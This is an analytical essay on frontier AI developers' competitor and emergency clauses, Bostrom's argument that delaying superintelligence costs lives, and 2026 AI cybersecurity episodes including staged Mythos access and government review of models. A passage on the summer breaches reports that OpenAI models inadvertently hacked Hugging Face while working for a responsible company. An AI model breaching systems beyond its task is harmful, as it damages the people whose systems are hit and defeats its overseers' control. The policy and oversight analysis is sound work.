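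Google DeepMind has been vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said that its decision to adopt the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It did not name an event that would change its decision, and later versions may differ. According to Semafor, its chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

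| Clause | Trigger | Who judges | Are outsiders told? | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI can help stop it | Anthropic, after consulting governments | Yes, "to the extent possible" | No end date |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | Board, after consulting the Trust | Yes, it must acknowledge the overall risk | No end date |
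| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | Yes, publicly | No end date |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high, and rivals' risks play a major role in the case for going ahead | Board and Trust | Yes, in a report that may have redactions | No end date, but a new report every three to six months |

None of the clauses requires the company to restore its old safeguards if the rival improves or withdraws its model.

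### Amending a policy instead of using its exception

Anthropic's public history of its policy, which runs to May 2026, records no use of an emergency or competitor clause. This is some evidence that none was used, because Anthropic reports much smaller departures on the same page, such as finishing one set of tests three days late. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so any use of its clause should also be public.

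But a company that can amend its policy has little need for an exception clause. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that such theft contributed little to the risks in question. That may be right, and the company could make the change without an emergency or a careless competitor.

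The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. Anthropic loosened its commitments in preparation for an emergency that, by its own account, had not happened. It followed the normal procedure for changes and explained itself publicly. But the 2024 footnote would have allowed a loosening only if a rival had become dangerous or was about to. By changing the whole policy, Anthropic avoided having to show that either condition had been met.

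### "If we hold back, someone less careful wins"

The competitor clauses all draw on a broader argument, which the Pentagon also makes about rival countries. It has five premises:

1. **A rival is close.** If the company pauses, another will soon build the same thing.
2. **The rival is less careful.**
3. **Holding back will not change the rival's behaviour.** The rival will not slow down in response, and the pause will not persuade governments to act.
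4. **Staying in the race helps.** The company will use its position to make AI safer, by enough to outweigh the risk that it adds.
5. **Nothing else will work.** The companies cannot agree on limits, and governments will not impose them in time.

The companies' defence is strongest on the fourth premise. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research. Safety researchers do need access to advanced models to study how these models fail. A company with a leading model also has more influence when legislators ask what precautions are practical.

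Anthropic (2026) adds that some protections may be impossible for one company to build. It cites a report by the American research organization RAND, which found that security capable of stopping the most skilled state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that had promised not to proceed without such security would have to stop, perhaps for years. It could instead define the requirement loosely enough to meet easily, but Anthropic thought that would undermine the point of having a policy, so on this view it is more honest to drop the promise early than to pretend to keep it.

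Anthropic can also cite what it achieved under the old policy. It built filters to stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. But this success is also evidence against the third premise, because it suggests that one company's commitments can change what its rivals do.

The argument is also incomplete without some estimate of how much difference one company's pause would make. Let *G* be how much more likely a catastrophe becomes if the less careful rival gets ahead, and let *k* be how much a pause raises the chance of that happening. Let *a* be the risk that the company adds by carrying on with weaker safeguards, and *e* the risk that others add when they loosen their own rules in response. Carrying on is safer only if:

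*k* · *G* > *a* + *e*

The slogan addresses only *G*. Suppose a catastrophe is 20 percentage points more likely if the careless rival gets ahead, and the company's own weaker safeguards add 2 points. If nobody else reacts, carrying on is safer than pausing only when a pause would raise the rival's chance of getting ahead by more than 10 percentage points. If others react in ways that add 1 point of risk, that threshold rises to 15 points.

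The value of *k* depends on the company's position. It is small for a company far behind, because a careless rival will probably get ahead whatever that company does. It is also small for a company with a long lead, which has time to wait, as Anthropic recognizes in its first commitment. The argument is most convincing for a company only slightly ahead of a much more careless rival, but any company in the race can use it.

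The companies that use the argument also can't all be right about the second premise. Each company knows its own precautions directly but learns about its competitors' mainly from their public statements, so two companies may each sincerely believe that the other is the careless one.

A company also has more than two choices. It can keep testing a model internally, though that also has risks, or release it in stages, for example to cyber defenders first. Either might preserve much of its competitive position.

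### How one exception can trigger the next

Critics mainly reply that the argument helps create the race it describes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic's pledge now lapses if someone else goes ahead first, and asked why any other company would then commit.

Suppose one company releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards. A second cites the first and relaxes its own requirements. A third might have ignored one reckless outsider, but it now sees a respected competitor lowering its standards and concludes that the industry has changed. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and the first relaxation could even rest on a mistake, since companies know little about each other's safeguards.

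OpenAI's fourth condition limits this process. If every company kept its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it was responding to, standards could fall towards the level of the least careful company but not below it. Anthropic's 2024 footnote had no such limit. Its current policy has one for protections against biological and chemical weapons, but makes weaker commitments about other dangers.

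Even with a floor, small increases add up. Suppose the first carelessly released model creates 10 units of risk, and four other companies respond by loosening their rules, adding 1 unit each. Each can truthfully say it increased the total by no more than a tenth, but together they have raised it by 40 per cent. A rule based on each company's separate contribution will not account for this combined increase, and OpenAI's third condition and Anthropic's marginal risk analysis could both have that weakness. Anthropic does at least promise to say when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

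Defenders reply that the pledge to pause would not have survived serious competition anyway. METR, a non-profit that helped to develop these policies, recommended in 2023 that companies include an escape clause in case others rushed ahead. But it wanted any company that used the clause to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Having to admit this makes the exception less tempting to use and harder for the next company to copy.

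In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, organized a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others about the danger, and the organizers cited the February rewrite as evidence. The statement drew more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the Center's newsletter.

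The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not all want Anthropic to restore its pledge. Anthropic was also an unusual target, since OpenAI had published a competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. But Anthropic had promised more. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. People who relied on that promise had reason to feel misled, whether or not keeping it would have made the world safer.

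### An attempt to remove the trigger

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies get out of the race by agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would raise each limit only when developers had shown that their safeguards were adequate, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

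Such an agreement would weaken the fifth premise, that nothing else will work. It would also weaken the first, because a company that paused at the limit would know that its main rivals had to pause there too. Anthropic has already promised to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that they have contained the risk, and an agreement with reliable checks might provide that evidence. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers.

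How capability is measured matters a great deal. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity score. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Its rivals would suspect this, and under the present clauses, suspecting a competitor of cheating could be enough to restart the race.

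A developer that refused to sign would pose the same problem, especially if it were in a country where the signatories' regulators had no authority. The signatories would have to decide in advance whether one outsider's release freed all of them from the limit. If it did, their agreement would contain a competitor clause for the whole industry. They could instead allow a limited response, such as raising the limit by one step for a fixed period, and have someone other than the companies decide whether the outsider had exceeded the original limit.

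## The argument that delay costs lives

The competitor clauses depend on what a rival does, but another argument for speed would apply even to a company with no rivals. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age, and a sufficiently advanced AI might one day cure both. On this view, these ordinary deaths are the emergency, and every week of review means more people die before the cures arrive.

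The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His earlier work helped persuade many people that AI could cause human extinction, and he still thinks it could. Here he considers when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than any human. He deliberately leaves out future generations, which philosophers call taking a person-affecting perspective.

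### The heart patient

Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works, it will add many healthy years. Such a patient could reasonably accept a high risk, or wait a while for a more skilful surgeon.

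In Bostrom's simplest model, the only choices are to launch now or never. Let *L*₀ be the average number of years people can expect to live without superintelligence, *L*₁ the number if a launch succeeds, and *P* the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives people (1 − *P*)*L*₁ years on average, so it raises life expectancy if:

*P* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly the gap between the world's life expectancy at birth and its median age. For *L*₁ he supposes that medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives 1,400 years. The limit on *P* is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

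That figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. If only one person in a hundred got the 1,400 years, the average would rise from 40 years to about 54, and the limit would be 25 per cent.

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where one reader pointed out that its simple model cannot distinguish a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone from the certainty of killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and he added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate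 killing differently from letting technology advance.

### Reasons to wait

Bostrom's next model allows the launch of AI to be postponed, as a heart patient can postpone an operation. In the model, safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5 per cent of people die each year. The best launch date is when the loss from deaths during a further delay would equal the gain in safety.

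| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

The wait before deployment is shorter when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and also when it is very fast, because waiting soon achieves enough.

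Several refinements favour waiting longer. Many people care less about benefits in the distant future. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3 per cent a year, the 8-month wait in the table becomes 2.6 years, and with a 50 per cent risk and no safety progress, the best choice is never to launch. Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, and including this caution lengthens most of the waits. A breakthrough against ageing that did not need superintelligence would greatly reduce the harm of waiting.

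Other refinements favour launching sooner. Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. Bostrom also argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

Even with caution and discounting included, the risk of catastrophe at Bostrom's best launch date remains high. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, it is still about 21 per cent at launch. If it falls by half each year, it is about 4 per cent at launch.

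### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom sums up his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving quickly until the system exists and then being ready to pause before putting it into full use. He does not propose skipping safety review, and he expects a pause to be most useful once the system exists, because researchers could then test it and use its abilities to help make it safer. In his model, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for the first three and a half months and 25 per cent for the following year, after which progress slows. The best pause in the model often lasts between a few months and a few years. These rates are assumptions, because there is no superintelligence yet on which to measure them.

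He also models a case in which developers do not know how dangerous their system is and run another test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. A more dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed date. Testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results, so his argument does not support a government that waives a test because people are dying.

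However, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another mathematical model of pacing AI, generally favours an early pause over a late one. In its main scenario, a one-month pause does more harm than good after about 16 months of rapid development. By then the existing AI is already dangerous to keep running, and new safety research has less future risk to prevent. A late pause can be better if stronger models make safety research much more productive, as Bostrom expects. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much easier it is to make a system safe once it exists.

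Bostrom also worries that a badly managed pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries, or a national security exemption might shift it from civilian laboratories to the military. A temporary moratorium might also quietly become permanent, as critics warn emergency exceptions can, and this risk deserves the same attention. He is more favourable to a leading developer using some of its head start to pause, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's present commitment to delay while it has a clear lead is similar. But Bostrom thought any lead at the time was only a few months, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

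### What a 90-day review must achieve

A simpler calculation shows what a review has to accomplish. Suppose a successful launch would end nearly all deaths, and count only people alive today. If they die at a yearly rate *m*, the chance that one of them lives to see a successful launch at time *t* is:

e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*(*t*))

The first factor shrinks as people die, and the second grows as the risk falls. Waiting a little longer therefore pays as long as:

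(rate at which *P* is falling) / (1 − *P*) > *m*

Delay is worthwhile as long as the rate at which it reduces the risk of catastrophe, divided by the chance of survival, is higher than the death rate. This is a special case of the earlier inequality for skipping a review, with the same people's lives on both sides. It leaves out the value of the time people live during the wait, and including that would slightly favour waiting.

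About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year, so about 0.185 per cent, or some 15 million people, die in 90 days. To justify a 90-day delay, the review has to reduce the risk by roughly 0.185 percentage points multiplied by the chance of survival.

| Risk before the review | Reduction needed, in percentage points | As a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.185 | More than all of it |
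| 1% | 0.18 | 18% |
| 5% | 0.18 | 3.5% |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.2% |

If the risk is 1 per cent, reviewers need about an 18 per cent chance of finding and fixing whatever would cause the catastrophe to justify the delay. If the risk is 20 per cent, they need less than a 1 per cent chance. If Bostrom is right about how fast the risk would fall at first, 90 days of work on the finished system would remove about a quarter of the risk, which is enough even if the risk is 1 per cent.

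The first row is the best case for haste. If the risk were 0.1 per cent and the launch would prevent most deaths, a 90-day review would lead to more deaths than it could prevent. But no existing test can distinguish a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent, so a developer who relies on that row is guessing at the risk.

Bostrom's results also depend on his death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which is one divided by 40. This rate produces the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a rate of less than 0.8 per cent a year. For a delay of months, his models therefore overstate the deaths more than threefold, and a 90-day review would have to cut a small risk by 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.2 to justify the delay. When safety research reduces the risk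 by 10 per cent a year, the simplified rule is to stop waiting at a risk of about 19 per cent with his death rate, but at about 7 per cent with the actual one. The lower rate is less suitable for a delay of decades, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

### What the calculation leaves out

The largest omission from Bostrom's model is people not yet born. One LessWrong reader reran it assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy to help future generations exist. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, falling by 10 per cent a year, this modest concern for future generations raised the best wait from 8 months to 11 years. The longer wait cut life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years and the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 per cent.

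Oliver Habryka, another LessWrong commenter, objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics, but thinks it may be part of a sound one and is worth studying on its own. That approach is reasonable, but as Habryka also noted, Bostrom states some conclusions without saying that they depend on the person-affecting view, including the claim that surgery is the right analogy.

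Jan Kulveit, also replying on the forum, pointed out that a count of healthy years leaves out other things people want. They may want their children to be happy, or the world not to end, or to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours speed, and that AI might help people understand the world better.

The calculation also treats superintelligence as the only cure for death. Researchers might extend life with ordinary medicine, or with specialized AI that nobody has to release to the public. Bostrom accepts that such advances would justify longer delays, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, as he does in detail for many other uncertainties. He expects medical gains from AI just short of superintelligence to come slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take time to reach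 the whole world.

Other omitted risks could strengthen the case for either launching sooner or waiting. A war or an engineered pandemic during the wait could kill people whom a superintelligence would have protected. But a failed launch could lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

### Risk without consent

A heart patient decides whether to have the operation and bears the consequences, but superintelligence would affect eight billion people, whose interests differ. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year should accept a 90-day delay only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 2.5 percentage points, while for a healthy 20-year-old a cut of less than 0.02 points is enough. Any launch date will therefore be too early for some people and too late for others.

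Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, centred his criticism on consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström objects that AI companies, unlike the driver, have asked almost none of the people whose lives they may be risking.

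He does not think everyone should have a veto, as a patient does in medicine, because that would stop every large project. He asks instead for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, objects that Bostrom's paper has "not a word about consent" and suggests that a launch should have the support of a solid majority of the world's people. Bostrom partly meets this objection in his answer to Kulveit, where he says that the patient in his analogy presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the options can inform a choice whoever makes it.

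A defender of speed can point out that nobody asks the dying whether they consent to a delay, and that a majority vote to wait would deny some of them a gamble they would gladly take. Consent therefore cannot show that waiting is right, but it is relevant to who may decide. A company that launches early exposes everyone to a danger it created, having decided for them that the benefit is worth the risk, and it stands to profit. Reviewers did not cause the diseases that kill people during a review, but they still have to justify the time they take.

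Häggström also warns against judging each release separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from AI development as a whole. If companies instead accepted 2 per cent for each new model, and the risks were independent, the chance of extinction would exceed 50 per cent after 35 releases.

### When delay becomes "murder"

Some people in the industry make a much simpler claim. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called it "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that could have saved them was kept from existing.

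Bostrom would agree that people die because of delay. But he weighs those deaths against the chance that a launch kills everyone, and often finds that some delay saves lives on balance. Andreessen's sentence covers any slowing of AI, including a review that finds a fatal defect, and contains no estimate of the risk. By calling deaths from delay "murder", he also treats anyone who asks for more testing as a criminal.

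Kulveit expected people to use Bostrom's paper in a similar way, quoting its surgery comparison to support acceleration and leaving out the conditions. Häggström also feared what policymakers might do with it. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible, and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message".

### Certain deaths and an uncertain rescue

In the ticking-bomb story, the police know when the bomb will explode and who can stop it. The deaths in the argument against delaying AI are more certain than any bomb plot, because millions of people will die this year whatever anyone believes about AI. But nobody knows whether a particular system will lead to a cure for ageing, or when. As the COVID-19 prediction models showed, a proposed remedy can fail even when the emergency is real.

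The deaths also come with no deadline. People have always died from these diseases and will keep dying until someone finds a cure, so the argument applies equally on every day of every review. The deaths are therefore a standing emergency, like the Pentagon's race with rival countries.

Even if AI eventually cures ageing, a 90-day review would delay the cure by 90 days only if everything else had to wait for the release. If clinical trials or drug factories are the bottleneck, the review may delay it by much less, or not at all. Medical researchers could also use the system under supervision during the review.

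Bostrom's calculation is about launching a superintelligence that could end most deaths, but most reviews are of much more limited systems. About 1.7 million people will die during ten extra days of tests on a customer-service model, but releasing the model sooner would save few of them, if any.

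## The AI cybersecurity emergencies of 2026

Bostrom's argument about deaths sets no deadline, so nobody can say when a review has taken too long. In 2026, by contrast, AI companies and intelligence agencies warned that attackers were only months away from having AI that could find unknown flaws in software, which would make every unfixed flaw more dangerous. Some people concluded that defenders needed the most powerful models quickly, while others used similar warnings to argue for holding AI back.

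### Why defenders might need the models early

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that such abilities would soon reach people who were not committed to using them safely, and that for defenders to come out ahead, "we need to act now". In June the company predicted that many other AI developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

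The Five Eyes intelligence agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) gave a similar warning in June, saying that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, wrote in an open letter that there was "a limited window" to strengthen defences, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. Some of the signatories sell the AI tools that defenders would need, but the forecast was at least partly right, since OpenAI's Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity by early September.

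Most of the six premises therefore look stronger here than in the earlier cases. The threat was real and probably close. Mythos Preview had already shown that it could do the job, because software developers had confirmed and fixed some of the flaws it found. The premise that nothing else will work is weak, because defenders could have the model without everyone else having it.

### Staged access to the Mythos models

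Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It admitted users in stages and later did the same with more advanced versions.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software |
| 2 June | About 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare |
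| Mid-June | Nobody could use the new Mythos 5, after a government order |
| July | A set of US organizations regained Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Security teams could apply for one of three levels of access |
| November | Vetted organizations in cybersecurity and the life sciences could use Mythos 5.2 |

Before the April announcement, Anthropic had tested the model's abilities and safety and had spent several weeks using it to look for flaws. Many partners had also used it for several weeks. Anthropic was discussing the model with US officials, but the announcement mentions no outside review that had to finish before the partners could start. In June, new organizations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before gaining access.

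Staged access is thus partly a check on the users, which makes it less likely that a criminal will get the model. But the model could still damage a trustworthy hospital's network. Testing has to deal with that danger, and a small group of expert users can help by reporting what goes wrong.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published by Anthropic on 2 June, stated that, to the company's knowledge, no AI developer yet had such safeguards. By 12 June, however, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public model that combined Mythos-level abilities with new safeguards. Anthropic must have been close to finishing these when it made the earlier statement, but the short interval makes it hard for outsiders to judge how thoroughly anyone had tested them.

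The main drawback of staging is that most defenders have to wait. About 200 organizations had been admitted or promised access by June, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would eventually need such tools. A rural hospital outside the programme could not scan its own systems with Mythos, but it still benefited when a partner fixed an operating system the hospital used. Anthropic chose many of the partners because so many others depend on their software.

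Wider access would also have helped less than one might expect from the number of excluded defenders. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing them. If developers could fix 1,000 a month, for example, the first 10,000 would take ten months, and more users searching for flaws would mainly add to the backlog. In the earlier formula, this bottleneck reduces *d*, the share of the benefit lost by waiting to release the model to everyone.

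OpenAI took a similar approach in September. It planned to release Astra broadly but to limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### A voluntary government review

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It required agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

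A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for review, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order's 30-day window is a maximum, so developers can release a model sooner, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order gives the government no veto and states that it does not authorize a mandatory licence for new models.

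A company in a hurry has no reason to ask for a waiver from a voluntary review, because it can decline to take part. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed out that the order, though voluntary, creates substantial institutions, including the classified tests. Those institutions could later support a compulsory review.

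About ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a model anyway. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, in return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security problems, report any misuse it found to officials, and help write standards for later models.

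The government cited national security, and it may have had good evidence. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from the vetted defenders who were using it.

### The summer breaches and the August framework

In July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the breach was one of several that summer involving advanced AI, and that some technology and government leaders renewed their calls for curbs. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

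The breaches changed what people wanted from a safety review. Until then, the debate over Mythos had mostly been about keeping it away from criminals and hostile states. Vetting users does not help if a model causes harm while working for a responsible company. Reviewers also need to know what a model will do when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

The White House completed its testing framework by its deadline at the beginning of August. The tests are voluntary for companies and measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A test of ability can show which models need close supervision, but not, by itself, which of them will misbehave.

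Critics also objected that they could not see the rules. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described the safety measures as secret and reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. By October the administration had still not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the framework a de facto licensing system and wrote that it was unclear which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

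The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected more specifically that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It also objected that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation proposed giving the assessments to federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, and having the national standards agency publish the criteria. It acknowledged that adding an assessor would take more time.

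Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test could help attackers choose a model, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But neither reason justifies hiding the criteria for trusted partners or the number of models that officials have reviewed and delayed. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the process to "a secret regulatory regime". He approved of the government's caution. But as with the Pentagon's waivers, outsiders cannot count the decisions or find out how often they were right.

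### The PHP flaws

An emergency in October tested the argument for giving AI to defenders. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. The following timeline draws on The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026):

- Security researchers audited PHP with the help of OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws to its developers.
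- Word of the flaws leaked early. Many people feared that attackers with AI would work out how to use them before websites could install a fix.
- On 21 October PHP's developers released emergency fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.
- By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

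This case is good evidence that defenders need capable AI early. Researchers used it to find two dangerous flaws in software that most of the web depends on before any attacker did, as far as anyone has reported. The case is weaker evidence for releasing such tools to everyone, because an unrestricted model could have helped attackers as much as defenders after the leak.

The quick fixes and the restrictions on websites may have prevented mass attacks in the first five days, so the lack of attacks does not prove that the fear was exaggerated. The restrictions were also easy to reverse, and the website owners later restored access.

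### The cryptography findings

In July Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers discovered with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

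The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes. Organizations were already replacing older encryption with post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to resist quantum computers. If AI found weaknesses in the new algorithms now, their designers could still change them.

By December the companies were far more secretive. On the 5th, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always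 existed'* that they would not publish their methods.

The NSA had meanwhile asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, added that Google had paused too. Anthropic had been waiting since October and Google since November.

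Withholding the methods is easy to defend, because security researchers commonly keep a flaw secret until people can fix it, and replacing encryption across the internet will take years. But even justified secrecy prevents system owners from knowing which algorithm to replace first and bitcoin holders from knowing whether the weaknesses affect bitcoin. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the government's warning.

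In April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of the details of flaws that were not yet fixed, and promised to reveal those details after a fix. A hash works like a fingerprint, so once the details are public, anyone can confirm that the company has not changed its account. A similar commitment would suit the December findings, although the wait would be much longer.

### Do the objections apply to a pause?

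A government that stops AI research because of a crisis is also making an emergency argument, so it should have to pass the same tests as someone who wants to skip a review.

The threat behind the NSA's request seems real. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that two companies found weaknesses independently and that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid. It is much less certain how close the danger is. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but its joint statement with two other agencies that day found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents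 no ‘immediate threat’*, read the companies' statement as strong evidence that no collapse of encryption was imminent. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

A pause may also not work. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' research. A pause limits how much there is to steal, but it does not stop Chinese researchers from making the same discoveries themselves. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters.

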